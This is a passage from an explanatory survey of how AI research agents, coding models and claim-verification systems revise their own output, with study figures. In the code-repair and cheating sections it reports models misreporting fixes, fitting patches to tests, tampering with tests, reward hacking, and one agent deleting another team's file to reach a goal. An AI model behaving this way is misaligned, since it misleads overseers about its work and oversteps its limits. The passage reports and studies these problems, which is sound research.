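When asked for one improvement, every agent returned a report with more unsupported citations than the original. Unsupported claims aren't necessarily false, because the category includes claims with weak evidence and claims whose cited pages failed to load.

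Self-reflection had a stranger effect on Sonar. In 68 percent of cases, its revised report had no citations at all.

### Adding a point and removing a falsehood

The high incorporation rate is weak evidence that agents remove errors. Most requests were for missing content, which an agent can supply by adding a paragraph without finding a false statement, deleting it or correcting other passages that repeat it.

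One of the test sets also lists things that a report should avoid, such as misinformation. When Chen and colleagues based a request on one of these, a revision succeeded only if it removed the unwanted content. But the published rate combines removals with additions, so it doesn't show how often the agents removed a falsehood. The break rate likewise doesn't separate omissions from errors.

### Earlier fixes that disappeared

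Chen and colleagues continued the content feedback for three rounds on 75 of the questions, adding one request each round. The agents met about 90 percent of the latest requests in every round, but they didn't always keep their earlier changes. Sonar's reports met 90 percent of the requests after the first revision, but only 66 percent of all the requests it had received by the third, although the earlier ones were still in its prompt.

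The 66 percent includes the newest request, which the agents met about 90 percent of the time. If Sonar also met the newest request at that rate, its final report met only about 54 percent of the two earlier requests. A user who checked each fix only when it arrived would have missed many of these reversals.

Over the three rounds, OpenAI's, LangChain's and DR Tulu's agents gradually gained coverage, and their average break rate fell from 33 to 21 percent. Sonar and Tongyi made little progress or got worse. By the end, the agents were between 9 and 26 points behind an ideal agent that met every request and broke nothing.

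### Feedback on how the agent did its research

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents advice about their research methods. A language model looked at which criteria a report met and missed, then suggested what the agent should research further or what kind of source to consult. It couldn't give the missing facts or name a specific document. For example, it told an agent analyzing the finances of CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, to use quarterly filings instead of annual summaries.

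The experiment ran GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash inside LangChain's agent on 50 research tasks with 1,998 criteria in total. The table shows how many criteria each revision gained and lost.

| Model | Self-reflection | First round of advice | Second round of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +174, −112 | +393, −126 | +237, −211 |
| GPT-4.1 | +158, −145 | +374, −166 | +219, −281 |
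| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +199, −198 | +301, −166 | +197, −123 |

In the first revision, the losses were similar whether or not the agent received useful advice. The advice mainly increased the gains, to between 35 and 40 percent of the criteria that the first report had missed. This is much lower than the 90 percent in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but Sabharwal and colleagues counted every unmet criterion, including ones that the advice didn't mention.

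In the second round of advice, GPT-4.1 gained 27.2 percent of the 806 criteria its reports had not met and lost 23.6 percent of the 1,192 they had, a net loss of 62 criteria. For both GPT models, the second round tended to improve weak reports and harm those that already scored well.

Some of the losses were new factual errors. When revising the CME Group report, the agent added a correct cash-flow figure for the first quarter of 2024, but it also changed a correct net income figure to a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from its list. The overall score fell from 14.0 to 10.1. The agent had received advice about where to look but still failed to find some of the data.

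### Rewriting the whole report

Much of this damage probably occurs because agents rewrite the whole report instead of editing the relevant passage. LangChain's agent plans, searches and writes from scratch in each round. Sabharwal and colleagues told it to retain "everything else from your previous report that remains valid", but it still had to reproduce that material in a new document.

They measured how much of the second version survived in the third:

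| Model | Cited web addresses kept | Five-word sequences kept | Met criteria lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.0% | 1.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2% | 6.6% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.0% | 26.7% | 9.0% |

GPT-4.1 kept almost none of its wording and lost the most criteria, while DeepSeek kept the most and lost the fewest. This fits the explanation, but three models are too few to establish it, and DeepSeek differed in other ways. Its final reports averaged about 10,200 words, compared with about 2,500 for the GPT models, so it had more room to add material without cutting any. It also searched far more.

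Chen and colleagues say that the causes of the breaks, the missed requests and the worse citations aren't yet fully understood. A re-generation baseline, which compares two reports written separately from the same question, would help. If those reports differed as much as a draft and its revision, seeing the draft would add little stability. Neither study's main results include this comparison.

### An edit plan and a separate reviser

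Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's feedback into a plan listing what to insert, delete or modify. For each edit, the plan gave the section and a few quoted words to mark the place. The agent was told to make only those edits.

In the second, a separate model, Qwen3-30B, revised the report. Chen and colleagues chose it because it was good at following instructions, and they let it search the web up to ten times. The table gives the results for content feedback, with changes measured in points from the first report.

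| Agent and method | Points broken | Change in coverage | Change in citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no remedy | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no remedy | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

Both remedies greatly reduced the damage to coverage. They helped much less after format feedback, where break rates stayed between 12 and 17 percent. Both still required a model to output the whole report, so any sentence could change by accident.

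Citation accuracy could fall even as fewer points were lost, because a point still counts as covered if the agent keeps the sentence but drops its citation or attaches a source that doesn't support it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent revised a report about the DeepSeek models, cutting its reference list from 34 entries to 20 and removing the in-text markers that linked claims to sources.

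For OpenAI's reports, the averages suggest that the separate reviser spread citations across more claims. The share of claims with a citation rose from roughly 51 to 64 percent, while the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell from 74.6 to 44.2 percent. These figures don't show whether the reviser invented references or cited real pages that didn't support the claims.

### Editing only the relevant passage

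If software copies the untouched text exactly, the model can't damage it. The difficulties are getting a model to work this way and choosing the right passages to change.

Supplying editing tools isn't enough. They didn't help in document-editing tests by Laban and colleagues, in which a model carried out an instruction and then its reverse, such as splitting a financial ledger into separate files and then merging them. A perfect editor would end with the original document. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. Even when it had tools, GPT 5.4 wrote files out directly at least as often as it changed them with code.

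About 80 percent of the loss came from occasional large failures, each lowering the score by at least ten points. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but made it wrong, which is harder for a reader to notice. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 percent on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 percent on those of about 10,000, roughly the length of Sonar's reports. These tasks involved reorganizing whole documents, so correcting one sentence should be safer.

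*MemMend* (2026) compares local edits with full rewriting more directly, on 886 questions about stored memories. Local edits raised word overlap with the reference answers by only 0.8 points and had no clear effect on an LLM judge's scores. The benefit might be larger in a long report, where there is more text to preserve.

Local editing can also leave a document inconsistent. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) tested ways to update summaries as new information arrived. Repairing selected words worked well for changed numbers, but full rewriting did better overall because many updates changed the whole story. If a report wrongly says a company won a lawsuit, correcting that sentence won't fix a later paragraph about how the company will spend the damages.

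*ScaffoldAgent* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent identifies the parts of its outline affected by a follow-up request, rewrites those sections and keeps the others. This protects the remaining sections as long as the agent correctly identifies every section that needs to change.

### Flagging every remaining fault

Models do much better when each round of feedback covers everything still wrong. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist averaging about ten items, and an answer passed only if it satisfied all of them. The models had four chances to revise.

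When the models had to find the faults themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best final pass rate, 31.3 percent, up from 29.5 percent. When they received feedback on every failed item, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7 to 98.4 percent and Gemini from 29.5 to 94.7 percent. GPT-5 reached only 79.0 percent, and the small Llama 3.1 8B reached 30.1 percent.

Lee and colleagues also gave Gemini the full checklist without saying which items it had failed. It reached 75.8 percent, so most of the improvement came from the checklist itself. Telling it which items it had failed added another 19 points. In another test, models that received feedback on only half of the checklist fixed those items but struggled with the others.

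The near-perfect scores don't conflict with the high break rates in Chen and colleagues' study. If a revision in *RefineBench* broke an item, the next round of feedback flagged it and the model could repair it. The research agents received one new request per round, usually with no feedback on what they had just broken. *RefineBench* also required no web research. Because Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, some feedback may have revealed part of the solution.

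Even the models in *RefineBench* could make correct work wrong when they revised without feedback. Between DeepSeek-R1's second and third versions, 19.1 percent of the judgments changed from correct to incorrect and 8.1 percent changed from incorrect to correct, yet its overall pass rate only went from 8.5 to 8.6 percent.

### Stronger agents

Chen and colleagues ran a small test of OpenAI's research agent on the more capable o3 model, using only ten questions because each report cost an estimated $5 to $8. After content feedback, the agent met 80 percent of the requests but broke 19.1 percent of the points it had covered, and coverage fell by 11.3 points. The break rate was 8.4 percent after format feedback and 4.6 percent after self-reflection. These break rates are lower than the o4-mini version's in the main experiment, but ten questions are too few for a reliable comparison.

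The research agents in these two studies used models much less capable than the best ones of December 2026. Newer models may do less damage, but Laban and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining damage could be harder to spot.

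## Repairing code, where a machine checks the fix

A person or a language model has to check a revised report, and either can misjudge it. Code is easier to check. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the programming language's rules. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. If a compiler or test flags an error in a draft, running it again on the revision shows whether the error is still there.

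These checks catch only some errors. A compiler can't check whether a program does what it was meant to do, and tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include.

### Errors left untouched and repairs that failed

LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, used a checker to correct descriptions written in SysML v2, a formal language for the parts of an engineered system and how they connect. Four models each translated 151 short texts about systems such as cameras and blood glucose meters, for a total of 604 cases. Whenever the checker found errors, the model got its draft back with the error messages and wrote a new version.

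The checker accepted 51.2 percent of first drafts, 84.4 percent after one repair and 94.4 percent after two. All 604 cases passed within seven repairs. Each of the first three rounds fixed about two-thirds of the remaining failures, much like the constant recovery rate in the two-state model. The harm rate was zero by design, because the loop stopped as soon as a draft passed.

LaVoie and colleagues also followed each error message from one draft to the next. Of 1,502 messages, 1,262 (84 percent) had disappeared in the next draft. They sorted the other 240 into two classes:

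- **Untouched:** the checker gave the same message and highlighted the same piece of code. This happened 155 times, or for 10.3 percent of all messages.
- **Attempted but not fixed:** the checker gave the same message but highlighted a different piece of code, which suggests that the model had changed the original. This happened 85 times, or for 5.7 percent.

When an error survived, then, the model had usually left the flagged code alone. This split combines all four models. The results for each model show how often its first draft passed and how many repairs a rejected draft needed, calculated from the published averages:

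| Model | First drafts accepted | Average repairs per rejected draft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 41.7% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2 | 41.1% | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 39.1% | 1.6 |

The "untouched" class may include some real attempts, because the right repair isn't always on the highlighted line. In one of the paper's examples of invalid code, a formula uses the height of a tire, but the tire's definition has only a width. The natural repair is to add a height to the definition and leave the formula as it is. If a model tried this and got it wrong, the error would count as untouched.

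A message can also disappear without a proper repair, for instance if the model deletes the line. The checker doesn't test meaning either. One text asked for a glucose meter that warns the user when its battery runs out, and a version with no warning could still have passed.

### Bugs in real projects

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, give a breakdown by model for 212 small changes that programmers had made to eight open-source projects, 187 of them bug fixes. Each model received the old file, the name of the function to change and the programmer's description of the change. It had one attempt. Two PhD students then compared the results with the programmers' versions. These are the totals across the eight projects:

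| Result | GPT-4o | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69 (33%) | 34 (17%) | 48 (24%) |
| No change | 15 (7%) | 26 (13%) | 47 (24%) |
| Wrong solution | 76 (36%) | 105 (53%) | 76 (38%) |
| Partial fix | 14 (7%) | 7 (4%) | 9 (5%) |
| Deleted unrelated code | 9 (4%) | 6 (3%) | 5 (3%) |
| Didn't compile because of undeclared names | 29 (14%) | 21 (11%) | 13 (7%) |
| All results | 212 | 199 | 198 |

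Here wrong attempts were more common than untouched code, probably because these models had only a general description and had to find the fault themselves, whereas the SysML checker pointed to a particular line. In one case GPT-4o returned three functions unchanged but stated confidently that it had fixed them.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two models are small enough to run on a laptop, so these figures are a poor guide to the best coding agents of December 2026.

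### Right and wrong review comments

Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, imitated code review using 538 short, buggy Python programs. For each program they prepared one comment that correctly explained the bug and another that confidently blamed a different part of the code. The table shows how often the revised program passed all its tests, calculated from the published counts.

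| Model | After a correct comment | After a wrong comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% |

Jaiswal and colleagues ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, yet most repaired nearly all the programs when given a correct comment. They repaired far fewer when the comment was wrong. But when asked separately whether each wrong comment identified the real cause of the bug, the models mostly said it didn't. The repair request had presented the comment as an instruction to carry out rather than a claim to judge.

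A model can fix the error a comment points out and still leave the program failing most of its tests. One program called a method (a named block of code) by the wrong name. When a correct comment pointed this out, Qwen3-Coder fixed the name, but 69 of the 99 tests still failed. When a wrong comment criticized how the program handled right turns, the model rewrote that part instead, and 94 tests failed.

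These results cover comments about bugs in short programs. Real reviewers also comment on design and readability, which tests can't check, and a change to a large project may affect many files.

### Errors that survived five rounds

Jaiswal and colleagues then took the programs that a model had made worse by following a wrong comment. For up to five more rounds, they gave the model a new wrong comment along with a test the program was failing.

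One of these programs was meant to count the changes needed to make a list's running totals alternate between positive and negative. The original bug concerned totals of zero. After the first wrong comment, Qwen3-Coder rewrote the program so that it handled zero but subtracted some changes from the count instead of adding them. For one input it printed −1 when the answer was 1. The model was shown this failure, but the mistake remained through all five rounds, and the program never passed more than 3 of its 103 tests. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the failure to the original bug, but their printed code shows that the new subtraction error caused it.

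Errors sometimes survived even without misleading comments. Another program was supposed to count the routes down a ski slope. Qwen3-Coder received only test results, and on one test its program printed 19 and 14 instead of the correct 8 and 6. After five rounds the program still printed 19 and 14, and it failed all 100 tests every time. Across the models, most of the repairs that succeeded with test results alone did so in the first two rounds. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with explanations of errors.

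Jaiswal and colleagues also argue that wrong comments cause damage that models can't undo, because most of the damaged programs stayed broken when the models later worked from test results alone. This broader conclusion is less secure. Those programs had already remained broken after five rounds of repair, so they may simply have been harder to fix. A fair comparison would start from the original versions of the same programs.

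They also conclude that more reasoning doesn't help. However, they limited each response to 5,000 tokens, and several models used them all on reasoning before writing any code.

### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

In all these cases the tests showed that something was still wrong, but a patch (a proposed change to the code) can also pass every test and leave the bug in place.

Wrong patches often passed the tests in Chong and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o wrote 75 patches for FFmpeg, a program that processes audio and video. They could test 56 of these, and all 56 passed. But the two students judged only ten of the 75 correct, so at least 46 of the passing patches were wrong. Programmers often hadn't added a test for the bug they were fixing, so the tests checked little more than whether everything else still worked.

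Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, found the same problem when a model revised its patches using test results. They studied 150 regression bugs, which break something that used to work, in Java projects. With test feedback, GPT-4o produced passing patches for 60 bugs, but only 18 were correct. The other 42 (28 percent of all bugs) passed the tests but were wrong, and 90 bugs (60 percent) had no passing patch. Without the feedback, 35 patches passed and 13 were correct, so the feedback added 25 passing patches but only five correct ones. Ho and colleagues suggest that the model was fitting its patches to the particular tests.

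In one case, the program put the digits of a timestamp in slightly the wrong position. The correct fix changed 30 to 29. GPT-4o used the error message to find the right line, but its new formula worked only when the fraction of a second had nine digits, as it did in the test.

In a second case, the models misdiagnosed the bug and lacked relevant information. A scheduling program had stopped accepting ranges that wrap around, such as from second 20 of one minute to second 10 of the next. An earlier change had added a strict rule to five fields, and the correct fix removed it from all but the year. The models treated the problem as an error in the limits and changed a maximum of 32 to 31 and one of 13 to 12. The program required the original limits, although the new ones look sensible for days and months. The few patches that removed the rule also changed the limits, which caused new failures.

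When Ho and colleagues gave GPT-4o the earlier change that had introduced each bug, it correctly fixed 39 of 200 bugs in Java and Python, 1.6 times as many as the best method without that information. This suggests that some of the failures happened because the model lacked information, not because it couldn't write the repair.

### Deleted code, special cases and altered tests

Some false fixes remove whatever fails. When Chong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add support for one special character to packcc, a tool for building parsers, it also deleted the code for three others. The project's tests caught this, but would have missed it if none had covered those characters.

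A patch can also include special cases for the tests. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, call a fix "valid" if the program runs and the observed failures are gone, and "correct" only if the underlying fault is gone. Their extreme example of a valid but worthless fix returns the expected results for the inputs that had failed and changes nothing else. In the ski program, such a fix would print 8 and 6 whenever that test came up.

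Testing the patch on other inputs can expose this trick. A proof tool can go further by checking the code against a written specification for every permitted input. But someone has to write the specification first, and the proof covers only what the specification includes.

An agent with access to the test files could instead change the expected answers for the ski slopes from 8 and 6 to 19 and 14, and the faulty program would pass. The project Reward Hacking in the Wild, described in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and a language model labeled 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody verified the complaints, and they can't show how often tampering happens because the total number of tasks is unknown.

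Agents may also find the answer instead of working it out. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed past evaluations and confirmed cases in which agents used information that the task wasn't meant to provide. One example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects.

### Cheating by current models

Stronger models write better repairs, but they can still cheat when a shortcut will pass the check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they saw any other agent's work. Flagging a cheat gave limited protection. Of the agents who saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34 percent still cheated.

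The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, not just code repair, and its rates are averages over 25 scenarios. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports the results for both Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
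| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than faked bug fixes, because the measure in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also includes crossing boundaries to reach a goal. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The lowest rates are far below the 33 percent that Vaid found, possibly because Vaid told the agents that passing the visible tests was enough.

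Cheats are hard to count because human inspectors and LLM judges can both miss them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one.

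## Systems that check each claim against a source and rewrite it

Prose has no compiler, so systems that correct it automatically compare it with something else, such as a web page, a medical guideline or the document that the text is supposed to summarize. Most of them follow the same steps:

1. A model or program splits the draft into atomic claims.
2. A search tool looks for passages that bear on each claim.
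3. A verifier reads the claim and the passages and decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't settle the matter.
4. A model rewrites the claims that failed.
5. The system splits and checks the new version, and repeats the process until the verifier rejects nothing or the rounds run out.

In the invented passage about the Suez Canal, an encyclopedia article would contradict the wrong year, and the system would replace it. No article will state that *The Khedive's Ditch* doesn't exist, so the verifier can only label the book as neither supported nor contradicted by the retrieved passages. A system that rewrites only contradicted claims will therefore keep the book, while one that requires support for every claim will delete it, along with any true claims the search didn't cover.

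### Where the method came from

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) described an early system that could revise text from any language model. PaLM, a Google model, wrote questions about a passage, and the system searched the web for each question and kept the most relevant snippet. PaLM then checked whether the passage and the snippet implied the same answer, and edited the passage only if they disagreed. Software discarded unusually large edits.

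Searching with questions made it easier to find evidence against a claim. One draft included the claim that California produces the most peaches of any US state. A search for the sentence itself found an article that supported it. A search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that listed South Carolina instead.

Gao and colleagues measured how many sentences the evidence fully supported and how often the revision kept the original intent. In PaLM's answers to factual questions, the share of supported sentences rose from 35.4 to 43.4 percent, and 90 percent of the revisions kept the intent. An older editing model called EFEC, given the same evidence, raised the share to 48.3 percent but kept the intent only 16 percent of the time, often because it cut the passage to a single sentence. Huang cites this comparison as a reason to report newly supported claims separately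 from how much of the already supported content survives.

RARR tended to keep claims for which it found no evidence, so some fabricated claims remained. It also made true claims false when the evidence was misleading. For example, one draft correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search returned a page from MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and the system changed NBC to MeTV.

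*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model checks its own answer without an outside source. The model writes an answer, writes questions to test it, answers those questions and revises the answer. In the more successful versions, it answered the questions without seeing its draft, because models that saw the draft tended to repeat its errors. Only about 17 percent of the names were right when Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, but about 70 percent of its answers were right when it answered a separate question about each person.

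Checking the lists in this way reduced the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 and the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. The lists lost more than a third of their right names, a drop that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. In biographies, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9 to 71.4 percent while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages suggests that supported facts fell from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography and unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5, so the biographies became more accurate because they contained fewer unsupported facts.

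In one of the paper's own examples, the system would flag a correct claim as an error. The draft places the Mexican-American War after the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The model generates a question about when Texas seceded from Mexico, answers 1836, and is then supposed to detect an inconsistency. Both dates are right because they refer to different events.

In *CRITIC* (2023), a model writes an answer, uses outside tools to criticize it, and corrects it, repeating the process until it finds no errors or reaches the limit on rounds. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers without outside data, especially in specialized fields such as engineering.

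### A hand audit of a cardiology system

In Masimov and colleagues' system, GPT-4.1-mini verified GPT-5.4's answers by comparing each claim with five passages from the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. The researchers checked the verifier's decisions by hand rather than assuming that every rejected claim was an error and every accepted claim was correct.

They wrote 160 questions, of which 100 described a patient, using details from published case reports, and 60 asked for facts such as the threshold for a diagnosis. They ran every question three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, which made 1,920 runs, each with a final answer.

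The verifier rejected 606 claims in the first drafts. Masimov and colleagues sorted them all:

- 284 (47 percent) contradicted the guidelines.
- 235 (39 percent) agreed with the guidelines, so the verifier had made a mistake.
- 50 (8 percent) were correct according to another source, and the guidelines didn't directly contradict them.
- 37 (6 percent) followed a different version of a guideline.

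Fewer than half of the flags were therefore right, and counting every flag as an error would have given about twice as many errors as the verifier actually found.

The same claim often appeared in several runs, so Masimov and colleagues grouped the 606 flags into 160 distinct claims and recorded what happened to each. A practicing physician confirmed the 59 real errors.

| Outcome | Real errors | Verifier's mistakes | Correct by another source | Different guideline version |
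|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended correct | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Harmed by the rewriting | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Still rejected at the end | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Varied between runs | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 59 | 75 | 18 | 8 |

When the flag was right, the system corrected 64 percent of the errors, or 78 percent if weakening eight other claims was enough to make them true. It left only one real error unchanged. Most of the real errors were small departures from the guidelines, such as a shifted threshold or a recommendation made too strongly, and the verifier had specific guideline passages to compare them with.

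A fifth of the correct claims that were wrongly flagged became false. The message to GPT-5.4 partly explains why. It listed each rejected claim with the verifier's one-sentence reason, and contained instructions to fix those problems and keep everything else. It presented the flags as correct, and the published version didn't include the guideline passages, so GPT-5.4 had little to check a mistaken reason against. Jaiswal and colleagues saw similar damage when they presented wrong comments on code as instructions.

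### What the false flags cost

These counts supply the values for the earlier formula, in which the net gain per flag is *pr* − (1 − *p*)*h*. Consider the 59 real errors and the 75 claims that the verifier rejected by mistake. The share of flagged claims that were really wrong is *p* = 59 ÷ 134, or 0.44. The system corrected 38 of the 59 real errors, so *r* = 0.64, and it made 15 of the 75 correct claims false, so *h* = 0.20. This gives:

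**net gain per flag = 0.44 × 0.64 − 0.56 × 0.20 = 0.17**

For every 100 distinct claims that the verifier flagged, the answers ended up with about 17 fewer errors. With these values of *r* and *h*, the system would remove as many errors as it introduced if only 24 percent of the flagged claims were wrong. A verifier can still be useful when more than half of the claims it flags are correct, provided the rewriting model spoils only a minority of the correct claims it receives.

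The result looks worse if weakening counts as a repair for false claims and as damage for correct ones. By that count, the system repaired 46 real errors and damaged 32 of the 75 correct claims, and the net gain falls to 0.10 per flag. It also weakened 11 claims that another source supported, which brings the damage to 43 claims, almost as many as it repaired. But losing a detail is usually less serious than stating a falsehood, so the two totals shouldn't carry equal weight.

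Counting distinct claims also slightly understates the verifier's performance, because real errors received more flags on average than claims flagged by mistake. Of the 519 individual flags in the same two groups, 284 were right, which raises *p* to 0.55.

### The 1.7 percent headline

Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7 percent) contained genuine errors, and that the system reduced false content "by roughly an order of magnitude". For the second claim, they compare 284 wrong claims in the first drafts with 32 wrong final answers. Those 32 answers contained 49 wrong claims, so the number of wrong claims fell about sixfold, from 284 to 49.

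Of the 49, 17 were errors that the rewriting had introduced, 26 were original errors that the system had failed to resolve, 3 came from differences between guideline versions, and 3 were new. The verifier also still rejected 27 claims in the final answers that had been correct all along.

A larger gap in the 1.7 percent figure is that it leaves out wrong claims the verifier accepted. It counts only errors in claims that the verifier was still rejecting when the loop ended.

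To estimate how many accepted claims were wrong, Masimov and colleagues had the physician check 100 of them without seeing the verdicts. The physician found five wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second model had disputed. After adjusting for this, they estimated that 3.2 percent of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. That is nine times the 49 errors behind the headline result.

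The number of affected answers depends on how the errors were spread. There were about 7.4 accepted claims per answer. If each had an independent 3.2 percent chance of being wrong, the share of answers with at least one error would be:

**1 − (1 − 0.032)^7.4 = 0.21**

About 21 percent of the answers would then contain an error, not 1.7 percent. This assumes that the accepted claims stayed in the final answers, which is likely because the system asked GPT-5.4 to keep them. The sample was small, and the published range for the error rate, 0.7 to 6.7 percent, corresponds to 5 to 40 percent of answers. The figure would also be lower if the errors clustered in a few answers.

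The overall improvement is smaller when the 452 accepted errors are included. Wrong claims then fall from about 736 before correction to about 501 after, a reduction of roughly a third. Over the published range, the reduction is between about a fifth and three-fifths.

All five errors the physician found were small, and none was a fabrication. Two gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another raised a recommendation to the strongest class. Some errors like these could still matter to a patient, and the estimate rests on one physician's judgment.

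Other results suggest that the verifier missed many errors. In a single run, it caught only 36 to 41 percent of the 59 confirmed errors, depending on the search method. Combining three runs with the same method raised this to between 71 and 80 percent. The true rates may be lower, because the 59 include only errors that the verifier caught at least once.

### Deleting, quoting or rewriting

The cardiology system always sent rejected claims back to GPT-5.4 for rewriting. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared rewriting with simpler repairs on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries that language models wrote from supplied documents or data. Human annotators had marked the words that the source didn't support.

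A trained detector first flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as faulty. Annotators found unsupported content in 740 of these and none in the other 176. A program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims, and the verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 50 percent went to repair.

Mulakkayala and colleagues repaired each answer in three ways:

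1. Deletion removed every claim that the verifier had rejected.
2. Substitution replaced the claim with the most similar piece of the source, or deleted it if that piece failed a check.
3. Rewriting had a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, reword the claim. If the new wording failed the check, the system tried substitution and then deletion.

The check blocked any replacement with a number, date or name that wasn't in the source, and ran the verifier again.

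One summary included this sentence about a woman facing criminal charges: "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both claims. Substitution and rewriting removed the date but kept the possible prison term. Substitution produced "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison".

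Three language models then judged whether each complete answer contained anything unsupported. The table shows the share of the 916 answers they judged faulty and the average share of text that was kept. Some figures are calculated from published differences and subgroup averages.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
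| Faulty according to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Faulty according to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 74.8% | 80.1% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order. Deletion left the fewest faulty answers and the least text, and rewriting left the most of both. The judges disagreed widely about how much the repairs helped, and all of them marked more of the unrepaired answers as faulty than the human annotators, who marked 80.8 percent. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

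Deletion may do better partly because it makes answers shorter. A judge labels an answer faulty if it finds even one unsupported statement, so an answer with fewer statements is less likely to be labeled faulty. The study did not test deleting the same number of claims at random, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ones.

The third repair is also only loosely "rewriting", since just 913 of the 3,014 rejected claims ended up with new wording. The system replaced 459 with source text and deleted the other 1,642, more than half. The results therefore show the effect of having rewriting available as a first choice, not of rewriting every claim. A more capable model might have produced more rewordings that passed the check.

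The share of text kept doesn't measure usefulness. In a restaurant description, substitution replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a sentence about the menu, which kept the text about as long but lost the original point. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure whether readers found any of the repaired answers complete, helpful or fluent, so they don't recommend one repair over the others.

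### Supported claims that deletion removed

Mulakkayala and colleagues also compared the verifier's decisions with the annotators' marks for the 6,921 claims that they could match to the original text. Annotators had marked unsupported words in 1,206 of these. The verifier caught 1,035 of them, or 86 percent, but it also rejected 1,549 claims that the annotators hadn't marked, so only 40 percent of its flags were right.

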